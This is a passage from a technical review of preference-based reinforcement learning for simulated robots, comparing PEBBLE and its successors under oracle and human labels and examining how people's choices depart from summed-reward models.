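| Door Open | 3,000 | Oracle | 80% ± 40 | Hu and colleagues |
| Door Open | 4,000 | Oracle | 100% ± 0 | Liang and colleagues |
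| Drawer Open | 3,000 | Oracle | 58% ± 41 | Hu and colleagues |
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | Oracle | 94% ± 8 | Liang and colleagues |
| Drawer Open | 10,000 | Oracle | 98% ± 8 | Liang and colleagues |

Cheng and colleagues list their budgets by error rate. This report takes their two Oracle budgets from the lowest band, assuming that it includes an error rate of zero.

No two teams in the table used the same budget on the same task, so the table can't directly test whether their results agree. The Walker scores are at least consistent, since they rise steadily with the number of oracle labels. The score of 877 is 92% of the 949 that Hu and colleagues measured for SAC with the true reward, so Lee and colleagues' claim that PEBBLE can match SAC on this task looks sound.

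The results on Quadruped are less reassuring. Lee and colleagues reported that PEBBLE matched SAC with 1,400 labels, but in the rerun it reached only 620 with 2,000 labels, about two thirds of the 925 that Hu and colleagues got from SAC. The 95% confidence interval from those five runs is about 380 to 860. Both teams list the same SAC settings for this robot, so the comparison is reasonable unless they trained for different lengths of time. Metcalf and colleagues ran the same code with 2,000 labels and came much closer to parity, at 0.94 of SAC's performance, although that figure is an average over the whole run. PEBBLE may well match SAC on Quadruped in some sets of runs and fall well short in others.

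On Door Open, PEBBLE seems to do worse with 3,000 labels than with 2,000. The unrounded score at 3,000 is 79.6% with a standard deviation of 39.8, which is exactly what four runs at 99.5% and one at zero would give. Liang and colleagues report 80% ± 40 for Sweep Into with 10,000 labels, which also fits four successes and one failure. When runs nearly always end in complete success or complete failure, one unlucky seed out of five lowers the average by 20 points, which is enough to explain the dip on Door Open.

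The number of labels may not be the only cause of the larger, 36-point gap on Drawer Open. The experiments with 3,000 labels also used a lower learning rate for SAC than the RUNE paper (0.0001 instead of 0.0003) and larger networks (1,024 units per layer instead of 256). Even with the true reward, SAC succeeded only 92% of the time in those experiments.

Cheng and colleagues also repeated B-Pref's comparison of simulated teachers. PEBBLE again did better with Equal and Skip than with Oracle, scoring 743 with Equal, 776 with Skip and 620 with Oracle on Quadruped. They used B-Pref's rule for Skip, which discards pairs of poor clips, so this is a better test than the random deletion that Metcalf and colleagues described. Meta-Reward-Net showed no such advantage, scoring 667 with Equal, 653 with Skip and 683 with Oracle on the same task. On Hammer, another Meta-world task, it did clearly worse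 with Equal and Skip. Ties may help PEBBLE in particular, or the pattern may be due to chance.

### Asking about what the agent does now

PEBBLE draws its queries from a store of past episodes, which holds 100 episodes in B-Pref. An episode on Walker lasts 1,000 steps, so a labeling session 100,000 steps into training can still include clips of the agent's first attempts to move. Hu and colleagues found that the current agent was unlikely to take the actions in the clips PEBBLE selected. Labels on such clips may improve the reward model overall, but they mostly improve it for states the agent no longer visits.

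Their main remedy is to shrink the store to the last 10 episodes in most tasks. On Walker, labeling sessions are 20,000 steps apart, so every query then comes from the second half of the period since the previous session. They choose pairs from this store at random and use one reward model instead of three. QPA also takes half of the experience in each of the critic's training batches from the recent episodes and cuts each labeled pair into 20 shorter pairs with the same label.

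They justify the focus on recent behavior with a bound on the critic's error:

$$\lVert Q_r - \hat Q \rVert \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

Here $Q_r$ is the current policy's true value, $\hat Q$ is the critic's estimate, $\epsilon$ is the average error of the learned reward, and $\alpha$ is the error the critic adds when it estimates values under that reward. All averages include only the states and actions that the current policy visits. At $\gamma = 0.99$, reducing $\epsilon$ by 0.01 lowers the bound by 1. But to improve, the agent also has to compare its current behavior with actions it rarely takes, and the bound doesn't guarantee that the critic values those accurately.

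The experimental evidence is stronger. Changing only PEBBLE's queries clearly raised the learning curves on Walker-walk, Walker-run and Cheetah-run. Drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the full store made results worse. The advantage on Quadruped-run disappeared with a store of 50 episodes, but a store of five wasn't always better than one of ten, perhaps because clips from so few episodes look alike.

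With all three changes, average return rose from 389 to 803 on Walker with 100 labels, and from 491 to 670 on Quadruped with 1,000 labels. The gains on Door Open (80% to 84%) and Drawer Open (58% to 65%) were far smaller than the spread between runs.

The 2017 method already collected preferences on the agent's latest experience. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that on-policy methods do this naturally. Their method, QPA, restores this practice while keeping the efficiency of off-policy learning.

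Querying recent behavior could make the finished reward model less useful for training a new agent, as happened in McKinney and colleagues' experiments when most labels compared good runs. QPA may avoid the worst of this because it collects labels on clumsy movement in its first sessions. Hu and colleagues did not test this, since they scored only agents that had trained alongside their reward models.

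### Getting more out of each label

SURF's cropping assumes that a person who prefers one clip to another would usually still prefer it if both clips started slightly later or ended slightly earlier. The teacher compares two 60-step segments. The program picks a length between 45 and 55 steps, cuts a piece of that length from each segment at a random position, and trains on the two pieces with the original label. The pieces must be equally long because the reward model compares summed rewards. One label yields 1,441 different pairs this way, although they overlap heavily.

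Cropping can produce a wrong label if it removes the moment that decided the comparison. For example, a robot that stumbles in its last three steps may lose the original comparison but look better once those steps are cropped out. SURF removes only 5 to 15 steps, which limits this risk. When Park and colleagues varied the cropping range on Walker, every range improved on PEBBLE, although the widest did slightly worse than the next widest.

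The second technique, pseudo-labeling, uses unlabeled pairs. If the reward model gives one segment a probability above 0.99 of being preferred, the program treats that prediction as a label. To pass this threshold, the two segments' total predicted rewards must differ by at least 4.6, or about 0.09 per step over a 50-step segment. On some tasks the threshold is 0.999.

It is surprising that this works, because a prediction of 0.99 already agrees with its pseudo-label, leaving an error of only $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$ to train the reward model. One possible reason is that a network soon memorizes 100 real labels, after which their errors are tiny too, and the optimizer scales up the small corrections that remain. The program also crops the pair after assigning the pseudo-label, and the model may be less certain about the cropped version, which would make the error larger.

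Park and colleagues added SURF's two techniques to PEBBLE separately on Walker with 100 labels. Each helped, and using both helped most. Smaller ablations on Window Open and Hammer showed the same pattern. With 400 labels on Window Open, SURF matched SAC, while PEBBLE succeeded about half the time. However, SURF used 60-step segments and PEBBLE used 50-step segments, so SURF's teacher judged 20% more behavior per label. This may have given SURF a small advantage unrelated to either technique.

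The rerun by Hu and colleagues confirms only part of this. They used SURF's official code, and they used the SURF paper's labeling budgets on its three locomotion tasks. On Walker with 100 labels, SURF scored 611 and PEBBLE 389. But PEBBLE did better on Cheetah-run with 100 labels (521 to 462) and on Quadruped-walk with 1,000 (491 to 458). It also did better on all three of their Meta-world tasks, by 11 to 30 points. Most of these differences are small compared with the spread between runs, and different SAC settings and labeling budgets may have affected the Meta-world results. Still, SURF's advantage on Walker does not seem to extend reliably to other tasks.

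### Filtering suspect labels

RIME addresses the reversed labels that B-Pref found so damaging. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the segment the teacher chose, the loss on that label is $-\ln p$. Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most $\rho$. Then the model gives the better segment a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$. If the teacher reverses the label, the chosen segment is the worse one, whose probability is at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$, so the loss is at least

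$$-\ln(1 - e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

For $\rho = 0.5$ this is about 0.94. In this ideal case, any label with a larger loss must be wrong.

In practice, correct labels can also have a high loss when the agent reaches a situation the model hasn't learned about. Cheng and colleagues therefore raise the threshold by a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses. The multiple starts at 3 and falls to 1 during training. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the threshold drops from 2.44 to 1.44, so the program ignores labels with $p$ below 9% early in training and below 24% later. If $p$ is below 0.1%, the program instead reverses the label and trains on it.

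They combine this with a warm start, in which the reward model learns to predict the exploration reward during the exploration phase. PEBBLE discards its critic when this phase ends, because the critic learned its values under the exploration reward, which is no longer used. With a warm start, the learned reward initially resembles the exploration reward, so the agent can keep its critic and loses less of what it has learned.

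The ablation, with five runs per score, shows that the two parts matter in different places:

| Parts added to PEBBLE | Walker, 10% wrong | Walker, 30% wrong | Button Press, 10% wrong | Button Press, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 749 | 431 | 93% | 22% |
| Warm start | 821 | 483 | 93% | 26% |
| Ignoring and reversing labels | 688 | 457 | 97% | 65% |
| Warm start and ignoring labels | 842 | 693 | 97% | 51% |
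| All three | 909 | 741 | 100% | 80% |

Filtering alone tripled the success rate on Button Press with 20,000 labels at the 30% error rate. On Walker, with only 1,000 labels, it hardly helped without the warm start. A filter based on the reward model's own predictions needs a reasonably good model, which is harder to get from few labels. Ignoring labels accounts for most of the gain on Walker at the 30% error rate. Reversing them seems to help on Button Press, but the standard deviations are around 30 points, so the benefit is uncertain.

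Cheng and colleagues also softened the labels to (0.95, 0.05), the same targets that Lee and colleagues had tested on Walker. With 30% of the labels wrong, the scores with and without softening were 425 and 431 on Walker, and 117 and 125 on Quadruped. Softening brought no clear improvement on Button Press or Hammer. This is much better evidence that softening does not protect against reversed labels than B-Pref's single test.

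They didn't test the 10% allowance from 2017, which reduces the influence of unlikely labels, but one of their other comparisons suggests it might help. They trained PEBBLE with mean absolute error, a loss whose influence on the model is proportional to $p(1-p)$ and therefore also shrinks when a label contradicts a confident prediction. This raised the score from 125 to 246 on Quadruped and from 22% to 71% on Button Press. The allowance is very easy to add and would be a natural baseline for any method that filters labels.

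*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also shows PEBBLE's weakness with wrong labels. PEBBLE's average return on Sweep Into fell from 850 with 10% uniformly random errors to 37 with 40%, though the standard deviation at 10% was larger than the average. Errors that depended on features of the clips were sometimes less harmful. On Hammer with 30% errors, PEBBLE's return was 1,214 under one type of feature-dependent error, compared with 437 under uniform errors.

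### Label-saving methods are less robust

SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net were meant to improve on PEBBLE, but all three did worse than PEBBLE when Cheng and colleagues reran them with mistaken labels. On Walker, PEBBLE averaged 692 over five error rates of up to 30%, with ten runs at each, compared with 584 for RUNE, 537 for Meta-Reward-Net and 211 for SURF. PEBBLE also scored higher than all three on the other five tasks.

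SURF's design could explain its result. Cropping turns one wrong label into many wrong training examples, and pseudo-labeling then spreads the reward model's errors to new pairs. The team didn't test this explanation by switching off either part. RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net don't copy labels, so they must do worse for some other reason, perhaps because they also rely heavily on a reward model that wrong labels have made less accurate.

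Researchers had developed and compared these methods mainly with oracle labels. A method that uses fewer labels relies more heavily on each one, so wrong labels can do more harm, but tests with an error-free oracle don't show this. Collecting more labels can help when some are wrong. On Quadruped, with 30% wrong labels, increasing the budget from 2,000 to 4,000 labels raised even RIME's score from 117 to 301.

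### How fair is the baseline?

The four teams gave PEBBLE and their own methods the same number of labels and mostly the same SAC settings. The new methods could still have an unfair advantage if they were tuned more than PEBBLE or if PEBBLE's settings were unsuitable for that number of labels.

RUNE shows the first problem. At each step, the agent receives the average prediction of three reward models plus a bonus,

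$$r = \hat r_{\text{mean}} + \beta_t\, \hat r_{\text{std}}, \qquad \beta_t = 0.05\,(1-\rho)^t$$

where $\hat r_{\text{std}}$ is the standard deviation of the predictions and $\rho$ is now a decay rate. Liang and colleagues tried three decay rates and reported the best results, but left PEBBLE at its original settings. The rates differ enormously in effect, since the bonus halves after about 700, 7,000 or 69,000 steps.

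If the bonus did nothing and each run had an 80% chance of success, PEBBLE would average 80% over five runs. But the best of three groups of five runs would average about 94%, so the useless bonus would appear to add 14 points. RUNE's reported gains are about this size, with success rising from 80% to 100% on Sweep Into with 10,000 labels, from 94% to 99% on Drawer Open with 5,000, and from 64% to 80% on Door Unlock with 2,500. The bonus may still help, especially as it also raised Preference PPO's success on Button Press from 46% to 64%. The comparison with other exploration bonuses is fairer, because the team tuned those too. Cheng and colleagues later ran the same search over decay rates for RUNE before comparing it with RIME.

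The second problem is that settings chosen for one label budget may not suit another. Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on Walker with at least 400 labels, while SURF and QPA were compared with it at 100 or fewer. Leaving PEBBLE's settings unchanged is transparent, but someone with only 100 labels would probably adjust them. QPA's main improvement is such an adjustment, reducing the number of episodes in B-Pref's query store from 100 to 10. Anyone tuning PEBBLE for small budgets might have found it without a new method.

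Hu and colleagues varied the labeling budget and the time between labeling sessions, and QPA outperformed PEBBLE and SURF throughout. RUNE worked about equally well on Door Open with three, five or seven reward models. When Liang and colleagues cut the number of queries per session on Window Close from 50 to 10, PEBBLE's success rate dropped sharply. This also cut the total number of labels by 80%, so the result is weak evidence about how often to ask for labels. All four papers kept PEBBLE's segments at 50 steps, and SURF, RUNE and RIME kept the reward model at three layers of 256 units, so their results don't show how much either choice matters.

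Recent papers make PEBBLE's scores harder to compare because they build on it in different ways. *PRIMT* (2025) builds every method it compares on PEBBLE, but with 100-step segments. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) keeps the original labeling schedule and uses ten seeds and the interquartile mean, a better standard than five seeds and an average. Some of its agents also start with a reward derived from 50 demonstrations, which PEBBLE lacks. On Meta-world, it compares success rates as soon as eight of ten runs of any preference-based method reach 100%. A slower method can score badly then and still solve the task later.

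Choosing an older baseline can make a new method look even better. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that its online method averages 665 on four Quadruped tasks, against 284 for Preference PPO. The comparison does not include PEBBLE. On the walking task, the new method scored 597 and Preference PPO 280. The earlier reruns of PEBBLE scored 491 and 620 on that task in different experiments, which suggests that the new method's lead over PEBBLE there could be small or nonexistent.

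## How human choices differ from an oracle's

PEBBLE and its successors learned almost entirely from oracle labels, which depend only on the reward inside each clip. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people's labels also depend only on this reward, apart from mistakes on close pairs. Knox and colleagues tested this assumption in 2022 by teaching people a task's rewards and then asking them to compare clips. People's choices depended on where a clip ended as well as on the reward inside it.

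### Summed reward and regret

If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the total rewards in two clips, the usual model of a labeler is

$$P_{\text{sum}}(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_1 - S_2)}}$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula in another form. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behavior from the same starting point. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that a perfect agent would collect from state $s$ onward. If actions have predictable results, a clip that starts in $s_0$, ends in $s_H$ and earns $S$ has regret

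$$G = V^*(s_0) - \left[S + V^*(s_H)\right]$$

The bracket contains what the clip earned plus the most the agent could still earn afterward. A clip without mistakes has a regret of 0, and the model predicts that people tend to choose the clip with less regret:

$$P_{\text{regret}}(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_2 - G_1)}}$$

In a grid where each step earns −1 until the agent reaches a goal, the best possible return from a cell is minus its distance to the goal. Two clips start 4 steps from the goal. The agent takes two steps toward the goal in clip A and two steps away from it in clip B. Both clips earn −2, so an oracle either declares a tie or picks one arbitrarily. But the regret of clip A is $-4 - (-2 - 2) = 0$, and the regret of clip B is $-4 - (-2 - 6) = 4$, so the regret model predicts that people choose A 98% of the time.

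If a coin worth 1 point is added to the path of the agent in clip B, the clip earns −1 and an oracle prefers it, even though the coin doesn't justify the detour. Clip B's regret is still 3, so the regret model predicts that people choose clip A 95% of the time.

A reviewer of the 2017 paper had suspected something similar. Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car speeding toward a wall. Before the crash, the car has lost no reward, so its summed reward is higher than that of a car that escapes the wall with a scrape.

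When results depend on chance, the general formula for regret adds up $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ over the steps of the clip, where $Q^*$ is the expected return after taking action $a_t$ and behaving perfectly from then on. This sum measures the quality of the decisions regardless of luck. For example, buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins and brings a high reward.

Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited labels based on regret always determine which behavior is best, while labels based on summed reward sometimes don't. This can happen even when the labeler never makes a mistake. Suppose an agent can play safe for 0 points or take a gamble that wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble gains 0.5 points on average, so the agent should take it. An oracle prefers a win to playing safe and playing safe to a loss. It would give the same labels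 if a win were worth 9 points, but the gamble would then lose 0.5 points on average, so no number of oracle labels can show whether the agent should gamble. A labeler like B-Pref's Stoc teacher would in principle reveal the size of the win, because its error rate depends on the difference in reward between the options.

### The delivery study

Knox and colleagues recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and taught them to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and either ended the episode. Each ordinary step subtracted 1 or 2 points, depending on the road surface. Coins added 1 point and roadblocks subtracted 1. The instructions presented the points as dollars.

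After practicing, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips from a 10×10 grid, answering "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers kept 50 of the 143 participants after screening, which left 1,812 labels on 1,245 different pairs.

Because the participants had learned the reward, the researchers could compare their choices with what each model predicted:

| Model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
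|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Fitted mixture | 0.548 | 58% |

The last column is $e^{-\text{loss}}$, a kind of average. The fitted mixture gives separate weights to the reward in the clip, the value of its starting position and the value of its final position. These weights are 1, 0 and 0 for pure summed reward, and 1, −1 and 1 for pure regret. The fitted weights were 1, −0.53 and 0.94. People therefore gave the value of the final position nearly as much weight as the reward, and gave the value of the starting position about half the weight it has in the regret model.

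Regret describes these choices better than summed reward does, but neither predicts them well, partly because no model can get a loss below 0.693 on a "same" answer. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the data can't show how often people and oracles would disagree about ordinary clips of a walking robot.

They also tested the 2017 allowance for random answers on these labels, fitting the rate to the data instead of assuming 10%. The allowance didn't improve any of the three models. This is only weak evidence against it, because the screening had already removed many of the people most likely to answer at random.

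To test the effect on learned rewards, the researchers split the labels into training sets of different sizes and fitted a reward to each set under both models. With about 180 labels or more, the rewards from both models always led to near-optimal driving. With roughly 20 to 90 labels, the regret model's rewards did so more often than the other model's.

The summed-reward model did this well only after the researchers collected extra pairs. With only the first batch of data, it produced driving worse than random. In some of the extra pairs, one clip reached the end of an episode sooner than the other, so the labels contained information about whether an extra step was good or bad. Much of the early failure therefore came from the reward's undetermined zero point, a problem Christiano and colleagues had avoided by removing variable-length episodes.

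The regret model is also much harder to use because computing regret requires $V^*$, which depends on the reward that the program is still learning. In the small grid, the researchers could approximate $V^*$ by reusing policies they had computed in advance, but no such shortcut is readily available for a simulated robot.

### Why the wrong assumption may do little harm

If people don't judge clips by summed reward, it is odd that a method built on that assumption works at all. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation. The optimal advantage of an action is

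$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

which is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. A clip's regret is minus the sum of its advantages. Both preference models therefore compare the sums of some number over the steps of each clip. If people choose by regret, a network trained under the summed-reward assumption learns the advantage, and the program then treats this as a reward.

In the example with the goal, each step toward it would get a learned reward of 0 and each step away −2. An agent that maximizes this total behaves just as well as one trained on the true reward, because the highest possible total is 0 and only optimal actions achieve it. It may also learn faster, because each reward immediately shows whether the step was a mistake. This could partly explain why human labels worked so well on Enduro in 2017. It can't explain why 1,400 oracle labels slightly outperformed the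 true reward on the robot tasks, because the oracle didn't judge by regret.

A weakness of the explanation is that the network learns only an approximation. If it gives the best action a reward of 0.1 instead of 0 in every cell of a ten-step loop, the agent gains 1 point per lap and may circle forever instead of finishing the task. The 2018 agents that got stuck repeating fruitless behavior, after contractors had rewarded apparent progress, may have found such loops. Making all episodes the same length protects against an error that is the same everywhere, but not against one confined to a loop.

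Knox and colleagues argue that it would be simpler and better to use the advantage directly, by always taking the action with the highest learned value. Their experiments used labels generated by the regret model, so the results show what would happen if people chose by regret. The evidence that people tend to do so comes from the delivery study. An advantage function also depends on how the environment works, so one learned for one robot may penalize actions that are right for a robot with a different body.

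### What instructions and training change

Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what happened within each clip, which amounts to asking them to follow the summed-reward model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later measured how far people can follow such a request. They again taught participants the rewards of a grid task, then tried three ways of steering their choices:

- They displayed each clip's total reward or regret next to it.
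- They taught people to calculate one of the two and gave them practice pairs with feedback. In a variation, people then had to apply the rule to a new task.
- They changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

The table shows how often people's choices matched each model, first in an untreated control group and then in a group steered toward that model:

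| Method | Summed reward, control → steered | Regret, control → steered |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed numbers | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a new task | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Reworded question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Without steering, people's choices matched regret more often than summed reward in all four experiments. Ties probably exaggerate the difference, because two three-step clips often earn the same total even when one ends in a clearly better position. Each group had only nine or ten people, except in the experiment with displayed numbers, and the significance tests treat one person's 50 answers as independent. For both reasons, small differences in the table may mean little.

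The large effect on summed reward, though, suggests that the 2017 instructions brought the contractors' labels closer to an oracle's. Christiano and colleagues gave the contractors written rules, which is more than rewording a question but less than training with feedback. Even after training, about a quarter of the choices on the original task didn't match summed reward.

People trained to use the total reward also agreed with their rule less than people trained to use regret. They rated their agreement at 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), compared with 6.3 for the regret group. Someone who disagrees with a rule may gradually return to their own judgment during a long labeling job, though sessions of 50 comparisons are too short to show this.

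Labels that conformed better didn't always produce a better reward. On the original task, labels from people trained on summed reward led to comparatively poor learned rewards. The researchers attribute this to the limits on what such labels can reveal. The same training helped on the new task.

### Slips, fatigue and disagreement

Synthetic labels hide other differences too. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in the 2023 workshop paper *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, list fatigue, distraction, delay, misunderstanding and disagreement among them. Measured rates are scarce, and most come from studies designed to answer something else:

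| Measure | Labelers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated mistaken labels, Atari, 2018 | contractors | 5% to 10% |
| Removed by screening, delivery study | crowd workers | 93 of 143 |
| Removed by screening, training experiment | crowd workers | 19 of 49 |
| Removed by screening, reworded question | crowd workers | 33 of 60 |
| "Can't tell" answers, training and question experiments | crowd workers who passed screening | 0.6% to 5.4% |

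The screening figures count people rather than labels, so they can look more alarming than they are. In the delivery study, 58 people failed a quiz about the rules. Of the remaining 85, 35 at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. If each person saw ten pairs with a sheep collision in one clip, a 5% slip rate would disqualify about 40% of them. The sheep-related failures are therefore compatible with the low error rate that Ibarz and colleagues estimated for their contractors. The quiz failures are more worrying, since someone who misunderstands the rules will repeat the same mistake. Screening also depends on questions with a known right answer, which may be hard to write for a task like a graceful backflip.

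Clear instructions reduced the number of "can't tell" answers. In the training experiment, people given no rule answered this way for 27 of 500 pairs, compared with 3 for people trained on summed reward and 9 for those trained on regret. So some of these answers reflected uncertainty about what the researchers wanted rather than about what the clip showed. The rates would probably be higher for videos of a fast-moving robot than for a path drawn on a grid.

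Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had measured fatigue in reinforcement-learning labeling, although research on surveys and other labeling work has found that answers change late in a session. The closest evidence from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues is a questionnaire in which people who learned to calculate regret and then had to apply it to a new task rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2 for those who used total reward. These ratings measure the effort of using a complicated rule more than tiredness. A more direct test would compare errors at the beginning and end of a five-hour session, which is about the time it takes to label for one Atari agent.

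Even correct human labels can arrive late. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a person may need seconds to minutes to answer a query. By then the agent may have abandoned the behavior being judged.

Labelers can disagree with each other, with researchers, or with their own earlier answers to the same query. Kaufmann and colleagues had to take measured rates of agreement from language tasks, where one team's researchers agreed with hired labelers on 38% of items in one task and 46% in another. The researchers agreed with one another on only 60% of a small sample. These figures don't carry over to robot tasks, where it is usually obvious which robot fell, but they show that disagreement doesn't always mean someone was careless.

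### What a random flip can imitate

The random reversals of B-Pref's Mistake teacher are a reasonable imitation of some human differences but not of others:

| Human difference | Can a random 10% flip imitate it? |
|---|---|
| Pressing the wrong key | yes |
| Answering some queries without looking | yes, if this happens evenly over time |
| Fatigue | only if the error rate rises during each session |
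| Errors on confusing pairs | no, because they cluster on certain clips |
| "Can't tell" answers | no, because the label is missing, not wrong |
| Delay | no, because the label is right but late |
| Judging by where a clip ends | no |
| Misreading what the camera shows | no |
| Wanting something other than a high score | no |

The last three are systematic, meaning the same kind of clip produces the same departure from the oracle every time. Suppose a person disagrees with the oracle on one pair in ten, and all of those pairs resemble the example with the coin. This person and Mistake both agree with the oracle 90% of the time. If Mistake labeled every pair five times and the majority decided, its error rate would fall from 10% to below 1%. The person would give the same answer all five times, so their agreement would stay at 90%.

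The crowd workers who compared whole Atari games for the 2019 study may have departed from the score in the same ways as one another. If each had made independent errors on 10% of pairs, a majority of six would have been wrong on less than 1%, but the most common answer disagreed with the score on at least 12% of pairs in every game. Either the workers erred on far more than 10% of pairs, or many of them misread the same games in the same way.

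A systematic difference isn't necessarily a fault. In the coin example, the person correctly identifies which agent is behaving better, while the oracle correctly reports which clip earned more reward. With the oracle's answer, the agent still has to learn through reinforcement learning that the detour isn't worthwhile. Problems arise when the program treats one kind of answer as the other, or when people want something that the programmed reward doesn't measure. Oracle experiments can therefore underestimate or overestimate the value of human labels.

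### The case for the oracle

Kaufmann and colleagues argue that researchers should keep synthetic labels as a core part of any evaluation, because they make experiments cheap and comparisons between methods consistent and fair. When an agent fails with oracle labels, the labeler can't be the cause, whereas a failure with human labels could be due to the algorithm, the instructions or an inattentive worker.

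Cost is also a serious obstacle. The delivery study paid each participant $5, or about 40 cents per label kept, and the total cost of $2,145 that Knox and colleagues report is about $1.18 per label. B-Pref used ten runs with 20,000 labels each for one method and one teacher on Button Press, which would cost roughly $80,000 to $240,000 at those rates. Long labeling jobs would cost less per label because workers need to learn the task only once, but few academic groups could afford enough seeds to detect a modest improvement.

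Results from oracles are weaker evidence when the methods being compared use different kinds of queries. Researchers usually count labels, but a person may take much longer to answer one method's queries than another's. For example, PEBBLE's entropy rule favors uncertain pairs, which an oracle answers as quickly as any others. Only an experiment with people can measure how long they take to answer such queries and how many errors they make.

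Some systematic differences between human and oracle choices can be studied without human labelers. Knox and colleagues used a program to generate regret-based labels in 100 randomly generated grid tasks, as quickly as ordinary oracle labels. For a simulated robot, researchers could estimate regret using the critic of an agent trained on the true reward. They could then run as many seeds as with an oracle and test whether methods tuned on summed reward still work when the labels depend on where a clip ends.

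## Agents trained on human labels and on oracle labels

The differences between human and oracle choices matter only if they change what agents learn. To measure this, researchers must train agents on both kinds of labels and score them the same way. The 2017 and 2018 teams did this with one human-labeled run per setting. Two later groups trained their agents offline, which made it practical to average several runs.

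Offline preference-based learning starts from a fixed set of recorded behavior. Researchers cut pairs of segments from it, collect labels on them and fit a reward model. The model then assigns a reward to every recorded step, and an agent learns from these steps without acting in the simulator. Researchers can reuse the same labels for any number of runs and algorithms, but the spread between those runs then reflects randomness in training, not how much the results would change with other labelers.

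Most of the recordings come from the public D4RL collection. On its scale, a score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. A "medium" dataset comes from a half-trained agent, "medium-replay" contains such an agent's behavior during training, and "medium-expert" mixes half-trained and expert behavior.

### Labels from the researchers

For *Preference Transformer* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues did all the labeling themselves because they expected crowd labels to be noisy. They answered 100 to 1,000 queries per dataset, each comparing two clips of about three seconds. They report that most datasets took at most ten minutes, including some with 500 queries. That would leave at most 1.2 seconds per query for those datasets, less than the length of one clip, so one of these figures is probably wrong.

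The paper's main subject is a new reward model. In the Bradley-Terry formula, it replaces the plain sum of rewards over a segment with

$$S = \sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ can depend on everything in the segment up to step $t$, and the weights $w_t$, which add up to 1, depend on the whole segment. The model can therefore attribute most of a preference to one moment, such as a fall. The agent receives only $\hat r_t$, without the weights. Kim and colleagues compared this model, a transformer, with an LSTM (an older kind of network with memory) and with an ordinary network that sees one step at a time, like those in the 2017 work and PEBBLE. All agents learned with an offline algorithm called IQL, with eight runs per score:

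| Tasks, four datasets each | True reward | Ordinary network, oracle → human | LSTM, oracle → human | Transformer, oracle → human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (four-legged robot in a maze) | 59 | 26 → 20 | 39 → 24 | 50 → 49 |
| Hopper and Walker | 84 | 80 → 62 | 86 → 71 | 80 → 84 |
| Robot arm (success rate, %) | 79 | 77 → 73 | 73 → 69 | 78 → 75 |

With the ordinary network, agents trained on human labels had lower average scores than agents trained on oracle labels in all three groups. Nearly all of the 17-point gap on Hopper and Walker comes from Hopper. On the Hopper medium-replay dataset, agents scored 63 with oracle labels and 12 with human labels, with a standard deviation of 30 in the human-label runs.

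The transformer's average scores are nearly the same with both kinds of labels, but individual scores differ widely in both directions. In the large maze, it scored higher with human labels than with oracle labels on recordings with hand-picked goals (42 to 23) and lower on recordings with random goals (20 to 45). The robot, the maze layout and the instructions were the same, so neither result is strong evidence about human judgment in general.

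Kim and colleagues also compared the labels and found that people and the oracle disagreed often on every task. In one pair, the oracle preferred the ant closer to the goal, even though it had flipped onto its back. The researchers conclude that tests with oracle labels can be misleading. Some of the disagreement was deliberate, however, because they had instructed labelers to mark down unsteady landings, wandering and walking on one leg, which the programmed rewards largely ignore.

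The AntMaze oracle is also hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues describe the task's reward as zero except near the goal. If the oracle used that reward, most pairs would be tied, and it has no way to declare a tie. If it picked a winner arbitrarily, it would disagree with a sensible person about half the time. The example with the flipped ant suggests that the oracle used distance to the goal instead, but they don't explain this.

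### Labels from a crowd

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) hired about 100 workers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. Each worker received written rules for the task and five examples that the researchers had labeled and explained. For Atari games, workers also had to play for at least ten minutes. The researchers checked the workers' answers against some expert labels of their own, discarded work below an accuracy threshold, and revised the rules when they noticed common problems.

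They tested these measures on a driving task, a left turn at an intersection. Adding the examples and then the filter each raised accuracy, and in the end the workers agreed with the experts on 98% of labels. The rules for the left turn were close to a checklist: reaching the goal beats not reaching it, a collision loses, and otherwise the faster car wins. The test therefore mainly measured how well workers applied the checklist, and the result doesn't mean that people would agree with an oracle 98% of the time.

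The full collection covers 30 tasks, with 2,000 queries for each except one, in which workers compared walking styles, which has 4,000. The stated total of more than 15 million steps counts both segments of every pair. About 12 million of those steps come from the 15 locomotion and maze datasets, where each segment lasts 200 steps.

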